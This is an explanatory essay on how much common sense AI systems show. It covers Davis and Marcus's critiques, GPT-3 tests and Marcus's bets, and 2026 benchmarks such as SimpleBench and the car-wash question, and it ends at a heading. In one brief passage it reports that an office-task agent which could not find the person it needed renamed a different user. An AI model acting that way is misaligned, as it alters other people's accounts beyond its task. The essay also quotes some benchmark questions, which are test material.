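Progress was slow partly because researchers had not yet written some of the theories a program would need to reason from. In 2015 they had good theories of time and categories, and partial ones of physical processes, plans and communication. They had done very little on what ordinary people know about living things or social institutions. Davis and Marcus put part of the blame on colleagues who kept studying the same few examples. Researchers had published more than a thousand papers on qualitative reasoning about space, but very little of that work concerned problems that might come up in everyday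 life.

The lack of a theory no longer stops anyone from building a program. Language models can answer questions about everyday biology even though nobody gave them a theory of it. But they are harder to test without one. If there is no account of what people know about illness, for example, a tester can only make up questions and hope they cover the subject.

### The horse's head

Situations that seem simple can have a complicated logical structure. In *The Godfather*, the film producer Jack Woltz wakes up to find the severed head of his horse in his bed. Viewers see at once that Tom Hagen, who works for a Mafia family, is threatening him. Davis and Marcus spell out what the viewers have understood, which comes to roughly this:

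1. Hagen could easily have Woltz killed if Woltz refuses his demands.
2. Hagen has the head put in the bed so that Woltz will realize this.
3. Woltz realizes why the head is there.
4. Hagen foresaw that he would.

Logicians could handle some reasoning about other people's minds. They had good theories of what poker players know about one another's cards, because it is reasonable to pretend that every player thinks the whole game through, but they had no workable theory of a teacher trying to figure out what students have misunderstood and how to correct it.

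A language model needs no special notation for any of this, so researchers no longer have to work out how to write it down. The model still has to keep track of who knows what. Current models can explain the scene with the horse's head, but they may have learned the explanation from more than fifty years of writing about it. A film that nobody has written about would be a better test, and Marcus later made a bet based on a test of this kind.

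### Many kinds of guess

Most everyday conclusions are plausible rather than certain, and people reach them in several ways. Suppose you ask a robot to bring some milk. It assumes that the milk is in the refrigerator, because milk usually is, and that there is some left, because nobody has said otherwise. It gives little weight to a four-year-old's claim that the cat drank it all. Researchers had theories of default assumptions, missing information and unreliable evidence, but Davis and Marcus pointed out that nobody knew how to make each theory work in all everyday situations, or how to combine them.

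Language models combine such guesses without anyone having to join the theories. Users still need to know how far to trust the result, and its fluency is a poor guide.

### The long tail

Davis and Marcus suspect that everyday situations, like three-word phrases, have a long tail, meaning a great many kinds that are each extremely rare. Some phrases, such as "of the year", turn up constantly. "Moldy blueberry soda" and "gymnasts writing novels" are easy to understand, but Davis and Marcus found no page with either phrase when they searched Google in June 2015. Such rare phrases are so numerous that a single book review contained at least eight that Google could find nowhere else. Similarly, a robot waiter may never find a dead cockroach in a glass, but it will eventually find something just as odd.

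Some made-up numbers show why this slows progress. Suppose that 50 common kinds of situation make up 80% of what a household robot meets, and that a million rare kinds share the other 20% equally. Each rare kind then comes up once in five million situations. If the robot can already handle the 50 common kinds, and its makers add rare ones separately, it improves like this:

| Rare kinds the robot can handle | Share of all situations it handles |
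|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 10,000 | 80.2% |
| 100,000 | 82% |
| 500,000 | 90% |
| 950,000 | 99% |

The first 50 kinds take the robot to 80%, and the next 10,000 add a fifth of a percentage point. Davis and Marcus think this explains why new lines of AI research often reach a mediocre level quickly and then improve more and more slowly.

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter from May 2022, Marcus applied the argument to systems that learn, which get a lot of data about ordinary events and very little about rare ones. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla "summoned" by its owner had driven into a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport.

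The table assumes, however, that the robot learns about each rare kind of situation separately. If what it learns from common situations also lets it handle nine-tenths of the rare ones, it handles 98% of all situations from the start. People generalize in much this way when they understand "moldy blueberry soda" from knowing the three words, as did COMET when it inferred why Gary was stacking kindling. The long tail is therefore a much smaller problem for systems that generalize well, but it remains a problem. A robot that meets 100 situations a day and handles 98% of them still makes two mistakes a day, and some of those may be dangerous, for example if it is holding a knife.

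### The pin and the carrot

When you stick a pin into a carrot, you make a hole. A program probably won't have that fact, so it needs a more general rule about sharp objects, and somebody has to decide how general. Davis and Marcus ask whether the rule should also cover nails in wood, staples in paper, a spade in the ground and a finger pushed through a knitted mitten. A pin in water makes a hole too, but the water fills it immediately. A program with narrow rules needs a huge number of them, while one with broad rules gets cases like the pin in water wrong.

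A program could instead compare each new case with cases it remembers. Davis and Marcus considered this, but replied that someone would have to choose which features to compare. In a language model, training determines the features, rather than a person. But training can result in a poor selection, so that a model handles one case correctly and then fails on another that any person would treat the same way.

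### A payoff that comes late

The last explanation Davis and Marcus give in their 2015 review is that partial progress on commonsense reasoning may bring little benefit, while software developers naturally prefer projects that are useful at every stage. Single commonsense facts are easy to collect but seldom useful. A complete commonsense reasoner would be worth a great deal, especially to people building robots, but a tenth of one might be worth almost nothing. Academic fashion also discouraged this work. Choi recalled in 2022 that until a few years earlier, "commonsense" had been a taboo word for anyone who wanted the mainstream of the field to take them seriously.

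This is a good explanation of why few organizations attempted anything like Cyc. But companies later found an approach that did produce useful results at every stage. A language model that predicts text slightly better is usually slightly more useful, and as companies improved the predictions, their models also gained a good deal of everyday knowledge. Once a product is right often enough to sell, though, its makers may have too little incentive to remove the remaining rare mistakes.

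### Simulating the world

Davis and Marcus have also argued against three shortcuts to common sense. One is to simulate the physical world in the way that video games do. A simulation starts with an exact description of a scene and repeatedly calculates what the scene will look like a moment later. For a falling ball, each step needs two calculations:

new height = old height − old speed × length of step

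new speed = old speed + 10 × length of step

The speed is downward, and the 10 is there because gravity increases the speed by about 10 meters per second every second. Suppose the ball starts at rest one meter up and each step lasts a tenth of a second. Its heights after the five steps are 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 meters, so it hits the ground after half a second. The true answer is about 0.45 seconds, and shorter steps would get closer to it.

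Some cognitive scientists think that people do something like this in their heads, a theory that Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, criticized. In their essay of late 2024, Marcus and Davis say that simulation works well only under four conditions:

1. The task is to predict what will happen.
2. An accurate physical model exists.
3. Accurate information about the shapes and materials is available.
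4. A fairly precise prediction is useful.

Everyday problems often don't meet the conditions under which simulation works well. Someone who finds a broken egg on the floor wants to explain how it got there rather than predict what will happen next. Most people know what would happen if they tried to cut firewood with scissors, but Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, doubt that physicists or engineers have good models of the dozen or so cutting tools in an ordinary house. People also have to reason about objects they can only partly see.

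Their best example concerns the fourth condition. You put some objects in a box, close the lid and shake it hard. To simulate this, a program has to calculate every collision, and the work grows with the number of objects and how hard the box is shaken. A person just uses the rule "An object in a closed container remains in the container." The simulations can also be wrong. In one comparison that Davis and Marcus cite, all seven physics engines predicted that three balls dropped exactly on top of one another would form a stack.

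The argument doesn't depend on hand-written rules, so it also applies to a trained system that predicts the world in full detail. But it doesn't apply to a system that simulates a thrown ball and uses a simpler method for the box. Davis and Marcus themselves call simulation an ideal solution in some circumstances.

### GPT-3 and the grape juice

A second shortcut is to train a language model on enough text and hope that common sense emerges. Davis and Marcus tested this in August 2020 on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. They published six of the results in MIT Technology Review as *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one story, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In other stories it generated, someone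 gets a table through a narrow doorway by sawing the door in half and removing the top half, and a lawyer goes to court in a bathing suit. Davis and Marcus concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more."

All six examples published in the article were failures, but it linked to a complete list with many successes. That list, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), contains 157 tests. Marcus and Davis used most of the prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable continuation and once with some randomness.

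In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failures on a newer version of GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one questionable one and one wrong one. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only the failures can detect improvement but not decline. They ran nearly the whole set again:

| Date | Tests | Successes | Failures | Flawed answers |
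|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

GPT-3 now gave fewer bizarre answers, but it still made many mistakes. In 2020 it had correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more arrive, there are seven frogs, but in 2022 it answered five. Another prompt described a photograph of Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 concluded that the photograph was taken no earlier than 1928 and missed that it could not be genuine. It also had trouble with problems like the pin-and-carrot one. It said that someone who drank cranberry juice containing bleach would spit it out, but that suntan lotion in the juice would have no effect, except perhaps on someone with an allergy.

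The rise from 45% to 50% could easily be chance with so few tests, and the grading was a matter of judgment. Davis and Marcus accepted an answer in which a teaspoon of lubricant made the juice "extremely sweet and syrupy", because the drinker spat it out. When GPT-3 advised a diner with cold soup to ask the waiter for a spoon, they counted the answer as a failure because it also suggested a fork or a straw as alternatives. They also wrote the questions to look for weaknesses and did not report how people answered them. Davis (2022) acknowledged this kind of selection in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, where he described another set of results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically".

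In 2020 GPT-3 gave the right answer about grape juice when the prompt explained that some mixtures were dangerous and offered a choice between "dangerous" and "safe". Davis and Marcus replied that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. This is a strong argument against relying on GPT-3, but it does less to show that GPT-3 had learned nothing about grape juice, since one wording did produce the right answer.

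By the end of 2024, Marcus and Davis accepted that newer models no longer made GPT-3's mistakes, but had found other mistakes. A model from OpenAI answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and it confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. The essay does not give the number of questions Davis asked to find these errors.

Marcus and Davis also cited TheAgentCompany, a test in which models did 175 office tasks with real software. The best model, Claude 3.5, completed 24% of them. In one task, a model was told to write answers to a file called answer.docx and wrote plain text, although the .docx extension indicates a Word document. Another model could not find the person it needed on a chat system, so it renamed a different user. This test is better evidence than the quiz questions because the models had to use what they knew without being asked about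 it. But the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the results describe the state of AI two years earlier.

### Learning from video

The third shortcut is to use a video generator. When OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen said that it "actually understands 3D physical reality" and might have basically solved the main problem of robotics. Marcus and Davis disagreed, citing faulty videos Colin Fraser had made with it, including ones of a person blowing out a candle and a person tearing a sheet of paper in half. They argued that a game engine keeps a record of each object and its properties, whereas Sora produces only a stream of images.

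The faulty videos are good evidence that a robot could not have relied on Sora. The point about images is less convincing, because a video generator outputs a stream of images whether or not it keeps track of objects.

### Does a stream of failures prove anything?

Marcus and Davis write that people can fix any one of these mistakes, but "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found."

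Their critics point out that newer models have done tasks that earlier ones failed. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander describes a cycle in which a company releases a model, someone (usually Marcus) finds simple tasks that it fails, and a larger model then does them. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports that GPT-3 correctly answered all the questions tried from Marcus's list of GPT-2's failures, such as how many cookies there are if each of two plates has one. (The prompt presented the answers as Stephen Hawking's, which may have helped.) In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd reran a task in 2025 in which GPT-4o had left out several US states, and found that a newer model, o1, listed all fifty.

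Companies might have corrected their models' answers to the published examples one at a time. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) raised this suspicion after GPT-3 gave the same sensible answer every time to a question that had once produced nonsense about the price of krill. But Davis and Marcus's own results suggest that OpenAI did not correct every answer, because their 2020 questions were public and GPT-3 would otherwise have scored much more than 50% on them two years later.

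Neither pattern shows how often a model fails. Suppose people ask a model 100,000 everyday questions each day. If it gets 5% of them wrong, they will find 5,000 mistakes. If a later model gets 0.1% wrong, they will still find 100, so new examples will keep appearing even though the error rate has fallen fiftyfold. The examples do prove that the model is not perfect, and a single mistake can matter a great deal if the model is controlling a machine. But "no robust solution" is a claim about how often models fail. To support it, a critic needs new questions chosen the same way each time and a rough estimate of how many mistakes careful adults would make.

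Alexander also disputes that silly mistakes show an AI has no model of the world. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* argues that people don't have a neat model either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well. Alexander tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, since nobody would conclude from a child's odd answers that the child understands nothing. I think Alexander is right that such mistakes don't prove a total lack of understanding. But no adult would expect someone to die from drinking grape juice, so Davis and Marcus had good reason to think that GPT-3 had not learned what people learn about drinks.

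### Skill, silence and bodies

Other critics thought researchers were looking for the wrong thing. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that everyday understanding consists mostly of skill rather than facts. People know how far to stand from someone they are talking to, for example, and adjust the distance in a crowded elevator or during a quarrel, though hardly anyone has learned a rule for it. If a programmer writes a rule, it will need exceptions, and further rules for when each exception applies.

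This was a serious objection to Hayes's and Lenat's projects, which both depended on writing knowledge down. It has less force against language models, because their training adjusts a vast number of numerical settings a little at a time, which is more like practicing a skill than learning a list. Dreyfus also thought that human understanding depends on having a body and human needs. That part of his argument still applies to language models.

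Choi agrees that hand-written rules were hopeless, but her reason is that they covered too little. She argues that formal logic needs an "oracle" to supply all the concepts and rules in advance, and no such oracle exists. Adding probabilities to a small set of rules does not make it cover more of the world. Researchers had also divided up the work badly. Those who studied logic made little use of ordinary language, and those who studied language mostly regarded commonsense reasoning as somebody else's subject. Choi proposed stating everyday knowledge in plain language and training models on it. But she considered even the 1.3 million statements in ATOMIC too few to cover what people know.

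In a 2023 TED talk, Choi compared common sense to dark matter because it consists largely of unspoken rules that affect how people use language. The text used to train a model therefore seldom states obvious facts. This matters less than it once seemed to, because people imply obvious facts in what they write. Hardly anyone writes that a pin can make a hole in a carrot, but many recipes say to prick potatoes with a fork.

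Brachman and Levesque think that AI systems lack a component that detects when a routine has failed and finds the knowledge needed to deal with it. Their argument applies to trained models as much as to logical ones. The agent that renamed a user had detected that it was stuck, but its workaround made no sense. A separate component may not be necessary, since further training might produce the same ability.

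Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2022 that common sense depends on models of how the world works, which machines would have to learn largely by watching it. In an interview that year, he gave the example that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He did not believe any text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models now answer questions about this correctly, so the example was a bad one. Text may still be a poor way for a robot to learn how hard to grip an egg.

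### Films, novels and kitchens

Marcus has made predictions specific enough for others to check. In May 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things:

1. Watch a film and accurately explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
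2. Read a novel and reliably answer such questions, going beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking with a non-expert.
5. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win the bet if AI managed three of the tasks, and Marcus later specified that a single system had to do all three. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stakes to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. A week after the first offer, Musk had not replied. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus set an earlier date for the film task, writing that he seriously doubted AI would be able to follow a new mainstream film by the end of 2025.

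Marcus did make a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. The list includes tasks involving films and novels but no kitchen tasks, because neither man wanted the result to depend on robot hardware.

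The bet is a poor test of common sense, though, because three of the ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries. Even if AI did the other seven, including all those that ordinary adults can do, Brundage would still lose unless it also did one of these three. On the prediction site Metaculus, early forecasters in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, even though they thought it 99% likely that AI would be able to answer questions reliably about a novel before 2030.

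On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. This was his own opinion, as the judges are not due to decide until after 2027, and he gave no results for films or novels. Nobody seems to have published a trial on his terms, with a new film or novel, a passing score and a group of people answering the same questions, so his doubt about films by the end of 2025 is still unsettled. His estimate looks too low for the task of turning proofs into a form that a computer can check. Five weeks later, he was discussing mathematical results from OpenAI that might have come from a clever use of Lean, a program that checks such proofs.

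The prediction about kitchens has held up best. No robot is known to cook competently in whatever kitchen it is placed in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in actual use was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". These shortcomings may be due as much to limits in hands, batteries and motors as to a lack of common sense.

### What Marcus and Davis say now

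At the end of 2024, Marcus and Davis still thought that AI would not mature until researchers worked directly on how to reason about objects and people that interact in space and persist over time. By September 2026 Marcus had found more to praise, calling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "pretty impressive". While playing unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra had written compact notes on the layout and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world.

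Marcus was right that such models are useful, but in 2022 he had also written that the field would have to stop depending so heavily on deep learning, the method behind language models. Astra's notes don't show whether that is true because, as Marcus complained, outsiders know little about how the system works. He called the system's robustness "THE key question" and expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

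Marcus (2026) was similarly cautious about OpenAI's mathematical results in October. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, he thought the new system could be a real step towards AGI or could have no use outside subjects where a computer can check the answers. In November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeated that language models were unreliable, but allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving". His main doubt there was whether they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars investors were putting in.

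## How much common sense do AI systems show in 2026?

The leading AI systems of 2026 answer most everyday questions correctly, including many written to trip them up. They still make mistakes that an attentive adult would not, and a small change to a question can cause one.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a test of everyday reasoning started by Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained. In one of its published questions, Beth puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg fries. The numbers given are enough to work out how many cubes she put in, but the question is how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute, and the most realistic answer is none.

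The test has 213 questions with six options each, according to *SimpleBench*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. Random guessing would score about 17%. Philip has kept nearly all the questions private so that models can't learn the answers from the web.

The table's scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from an older copy of SimpleBench's page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. The score for Claude Fable 5 comes from SimpleBench's later page, and the score for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the 8 September leaderboard by the browser company Tabbit.

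| Who answered | Model released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | – | 83.7% |

On the September leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%, just behind Claude Fable 5.1, and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%. The leaderboard doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months later.

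The human score of 83.7% is uncertain because it comes from only nine native English speakers who, according to Tabbit, answered 25 random questions each. With 225 answers in total, or about one per question, chance could move the result by about five percentage points either way. Philip wrote in 2024 that English speakers, including smart high-school students, could score over 90%. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is therefore too small to show that it is better than people at these questions. There are also too few answers per question to tell whether the people who missed one were careless or had a reasonable objection to the official answer.

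The rise from 18% to 87% in two years, however, is far too large to be chance, and leaked answers are an unlikely explanation because so few of the questions are public. The 18% score exaggerates how bad the early models were, because the questions were meant to be hard for the models of the time. The test's instructions also include a hint that ordinary users don't give, "you always pick the most realistic answer".

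### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car. He added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is an implicit constraint, an unstated condition that a sensible answer must meet.

The question resembles McCarthy's 1958 airport example, but his rules would not have helped answer it, because they covered how driving changes the driver's location but not the car's.

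Opper, a company that gives customers access to many AI models, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose driving when asked once. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five chose driving every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never. The five were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, old model, while the much more capable GPT-5.2 chose walking all ten times, so the results did not closely follow general ability.

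Opper also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose to drive. Just seven of the 53 models did better. Respondents only had to press one of two buttons, and some probably did so without reading carefully, so the survey doesn't show that three in ten adults would actually go to a car wash without their car. A single wrong answer to this question is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks common sense.

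The models' mistakes were harder to excuse because Opper required them to write out their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Sonar, one of Perplexity's models, correctly recommended driving the first time, but it reasoned that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 meters therefore pollutes less. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

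Asking the newest models Kévin's exact question would now prove little. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, said people could no longer reproduce the failure because "it's been learned." A tester needs to ask about different errands to find out whether a model has learned more than the answer to one famous question.

### How distance affects the answer

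Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied seven models whose makers have released them for anyone to run. With such a model, researchers can read off the probability of each answer directly, without asking the question many times. They used the log-odds, the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of 0 means the model is equally likely to give either answer. A positive score means it is more likely to choose walking, and each additional point multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7.

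They tested three errands: washing a car 100 meters away, filling its tank 50 meters away and replacing a flat tire 80 meters away. Each errand came in six wordings. Six of the seven models favored walking in every version of the car wash question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. At the lower end, walking was about nine times as likely as driving, and at the upper end about a million times. Counting all three errands, these six models got only 9 of 108 prompts right. (The other two errands are a little less clear-cut, since a person could carry back a can of fuel or roll a wheel down the street.)

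Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As a control, they did the same with trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. Distance should make no difference to the car wash question, so a model that treated the car as essential would favor driving at every distance. Instead, the scores for the car wash fell as the distance grew, following nearly the same curve as the scores for coffee. Needing the car just lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount:

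score for car wash ≈ score for coffee shop + shift

Suppose a model scores +8 for a coffee shop 10 meters away, and changing the destination to a car wash shifts the score by −5. The score for the car wash is then about +3, which still favors walking by about 20 to 1. As the distance grows, the score for the coffee shop falls, and eventually the shift is enough to change the answer to driving. For the six models that failed, this happened between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

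The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of its 18 prompts right, but its scores followed the same pattern. Even for coffee 10 meters away, it favored walking only slightly, with a score of +0.9. The average shift of −2.5 brings that to about −1.6, which makes driving five times as likely as walking. Its success did not carry over to Opper's test, which used different wording and a distance of 50 meters. There it chose to drive only once in ten tries.

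The need to wash the car affected these models' answers, or there would have been no shift. They weighed it against the short distance, when it should have decided the answer by itself. But the experiment made them answer without reasoning first, and all seven were much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### When the constraint goes away

A model can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. If it has learned that "drive" is the safe answer to questions like this, it will recommend driving to the car wash even when the user only wants to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a few words. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on each answer.

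They gave the pairs to ten models in July 2026. The table shows how often some of the models chose the answer that the constraint calls for, such as driving. An ideal system would always choose it when the constraint applies and never when it doesn't. The last column is the difference between the two rates, calculated before rounding.

| Who answered | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Difference |
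|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but in nearly a fifth of its answers to the changed questions it applied a constraint that had been removed. It ranked fourth of the ten models on the difference between the two columns. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the raters, and that comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because pairs were kept or dropped according to the raters' agreement.

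However, walking to the car wash is a more serious kind of mistake than driving 50 meters to buy a gift card, because it leaves the car unwashed rather than just wasting a little fuel. The models made the more serious kind mainly when something had to be brought along. When the constraint applied, they answered 73% of those questions correctly, and at least 92% of each other kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

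Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in automatic grading. They told GPT-5.4 about the constraint and had it grade answers to both versions of the questions. It marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to versions without the constraint. It made no mistakes when its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response. Researchers who use one model to grade another could easily mistake these grading errors for a lack of common sense in the model they are testing.

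### Having the fact and using it

Models that recommend walking to the car wash usually seem to know that the car must be there, but fail to use that knowledge. In Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the question wrong 20 times out of 20 when it had no other instructions. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question points to the mistake, but it doesn't supply any fact about cars.

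Jo also tried adding instructions beforehand. One set described the user, including the model of the car and where it was parked, in the driveway. Another was STAR, a template that job applicants use to answer interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result. The facts about the user alone raised the score from 0% to 30%, the template alone to 85%, and the two together to 95%.

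The responses suggest that the template worked because it made the model state the task before choosing an action. The stated task was mainly about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in all three wrong ones. Once the model had written that the car had to get there, the rest of its answer could build on that.

The improvement did not carry over to a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the question right in all 100 tries with the short template alone. Jo then put the same template inside more than 60 lines of instructions for an interview-coaching program. The model scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 tries each. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to give its answer first.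 One response recommended walking, then went through the template and correctly noted that the car had to be there.

These experiments used one question and two versions of one company's model, with its longer reasoning mode turned off in the second experiment. They also never removed the constraint, so some of the improvement could have come from a general push towards driving. Li and colleagues checked for this with three similar instructions on four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the paired questions apart, by about four points. Jo's results do show that a model's common sense on a given question can depend heavily on instructions unrelated to it.

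Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked at the same gap using 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 meters under water or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. Each request also contains numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not go ahead with the calculation.

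Of the 12 models Wu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. When asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task, the models could often supply it. Sometimes a model pointed out the problem and then carried out the task anyway. GLM-5.1 did this with 44% of the requests, and Claude Opus 4.7 with 13.5%.

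Wu and colleagues call the tendency to follow prominent details and overlook unstated requirements "salience bias". Their scores don't measure how common it is, because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote the ones it handled correctly to hide the problem better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% on these requests but made no mistakes on Li and colleagues' 100 questions when the constraint applied. Some of the failures may also reflect a kind of politeness, in which the model answers an absurd question as asked. People usually just do the arithmetic when a school problem describes an absurd situation, and a model could reasonably treat a question about trips with a slotted spoon the same way.

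### Easy questions, asked again and again

Researchers had noticed before 2026 that small changes to a problem could turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. In 2024 Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues published a family of problems called *Alice in Wonderland*. In one, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the solver must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Most leading models of the time usually got such problems wrong, and some did much better or worse when only the numbers changed. Those models are long out of date. The original problem has also been on the web for more than two years, so a model that solves it now may just have learned the answer.

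Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to much newer models in November 2026. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy prompts in groups of one question and three close variants. They wanted questions that people could solve without expertise and that would make a model look absurd if it failed. In May and June they tested each original question on five models and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four tries. Most of the prompts remain unpublished.

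The best five of the 18 models they later tested got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. With four tries, they solved every variant at least once. But when a model had to be right every time on all four variants, these five averaged 85.8%, failing at least once on about one group in seven. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). None of Google's own models came first (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

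This is good evidence that the best models can do nearly all of these tasks, but not quite every time. It is weaker evidence about common sense, because only four of the 136 groups are about commonsense and physical reasoning. In one published example, a model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Visual questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text questions. Miscounting mugs would still be a problem for a robot, but it is a failure of vision rather than a failure to know what mugs are for.

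Comparing models with people is also harder than it seems. A person who answers hundreds of easy questions will get a few wrong through boredom or haste, as many of Opper's respondents probably did. But people usually notice when a question matters and slow down, and a company that uses a model to handle thousands of requests a day needs to know whether the model will do the same.

### When the usual answer is wrong

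Common sense includes knowing what usually happens and noticing when something unusual is happening. *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, describes a drawing game that tested both. Nine models wrote code to draw 150 words and phrases, producing 1,350 pictures, and then made 11,961 guesses about what the pictures showed.

The models scored between 70 and 87 out of 100 on ordinary words, but none scored higher than 34 on scenes that reverse the usual order of things. Most guesses about a mouse chasing a cat were wrong, and no model recognized a cat cleaning up after a person. When a picture was at all unclear, the models tended to choose the familiar version of the scene.

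This is a new form of the penguin problem. It is reasonable to assume that a cat is chasing a mouse until you see that the mouse is behind the cat. But we can't tell from the game whether the models kept to the usual assumption or the drawings were bad. Nobody tested people on the same pictures, and a person might well make the same guess from a rough sketch. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which got nearly the same overall scores, so the difficulty was not limited to weak models.

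### Videos and robots

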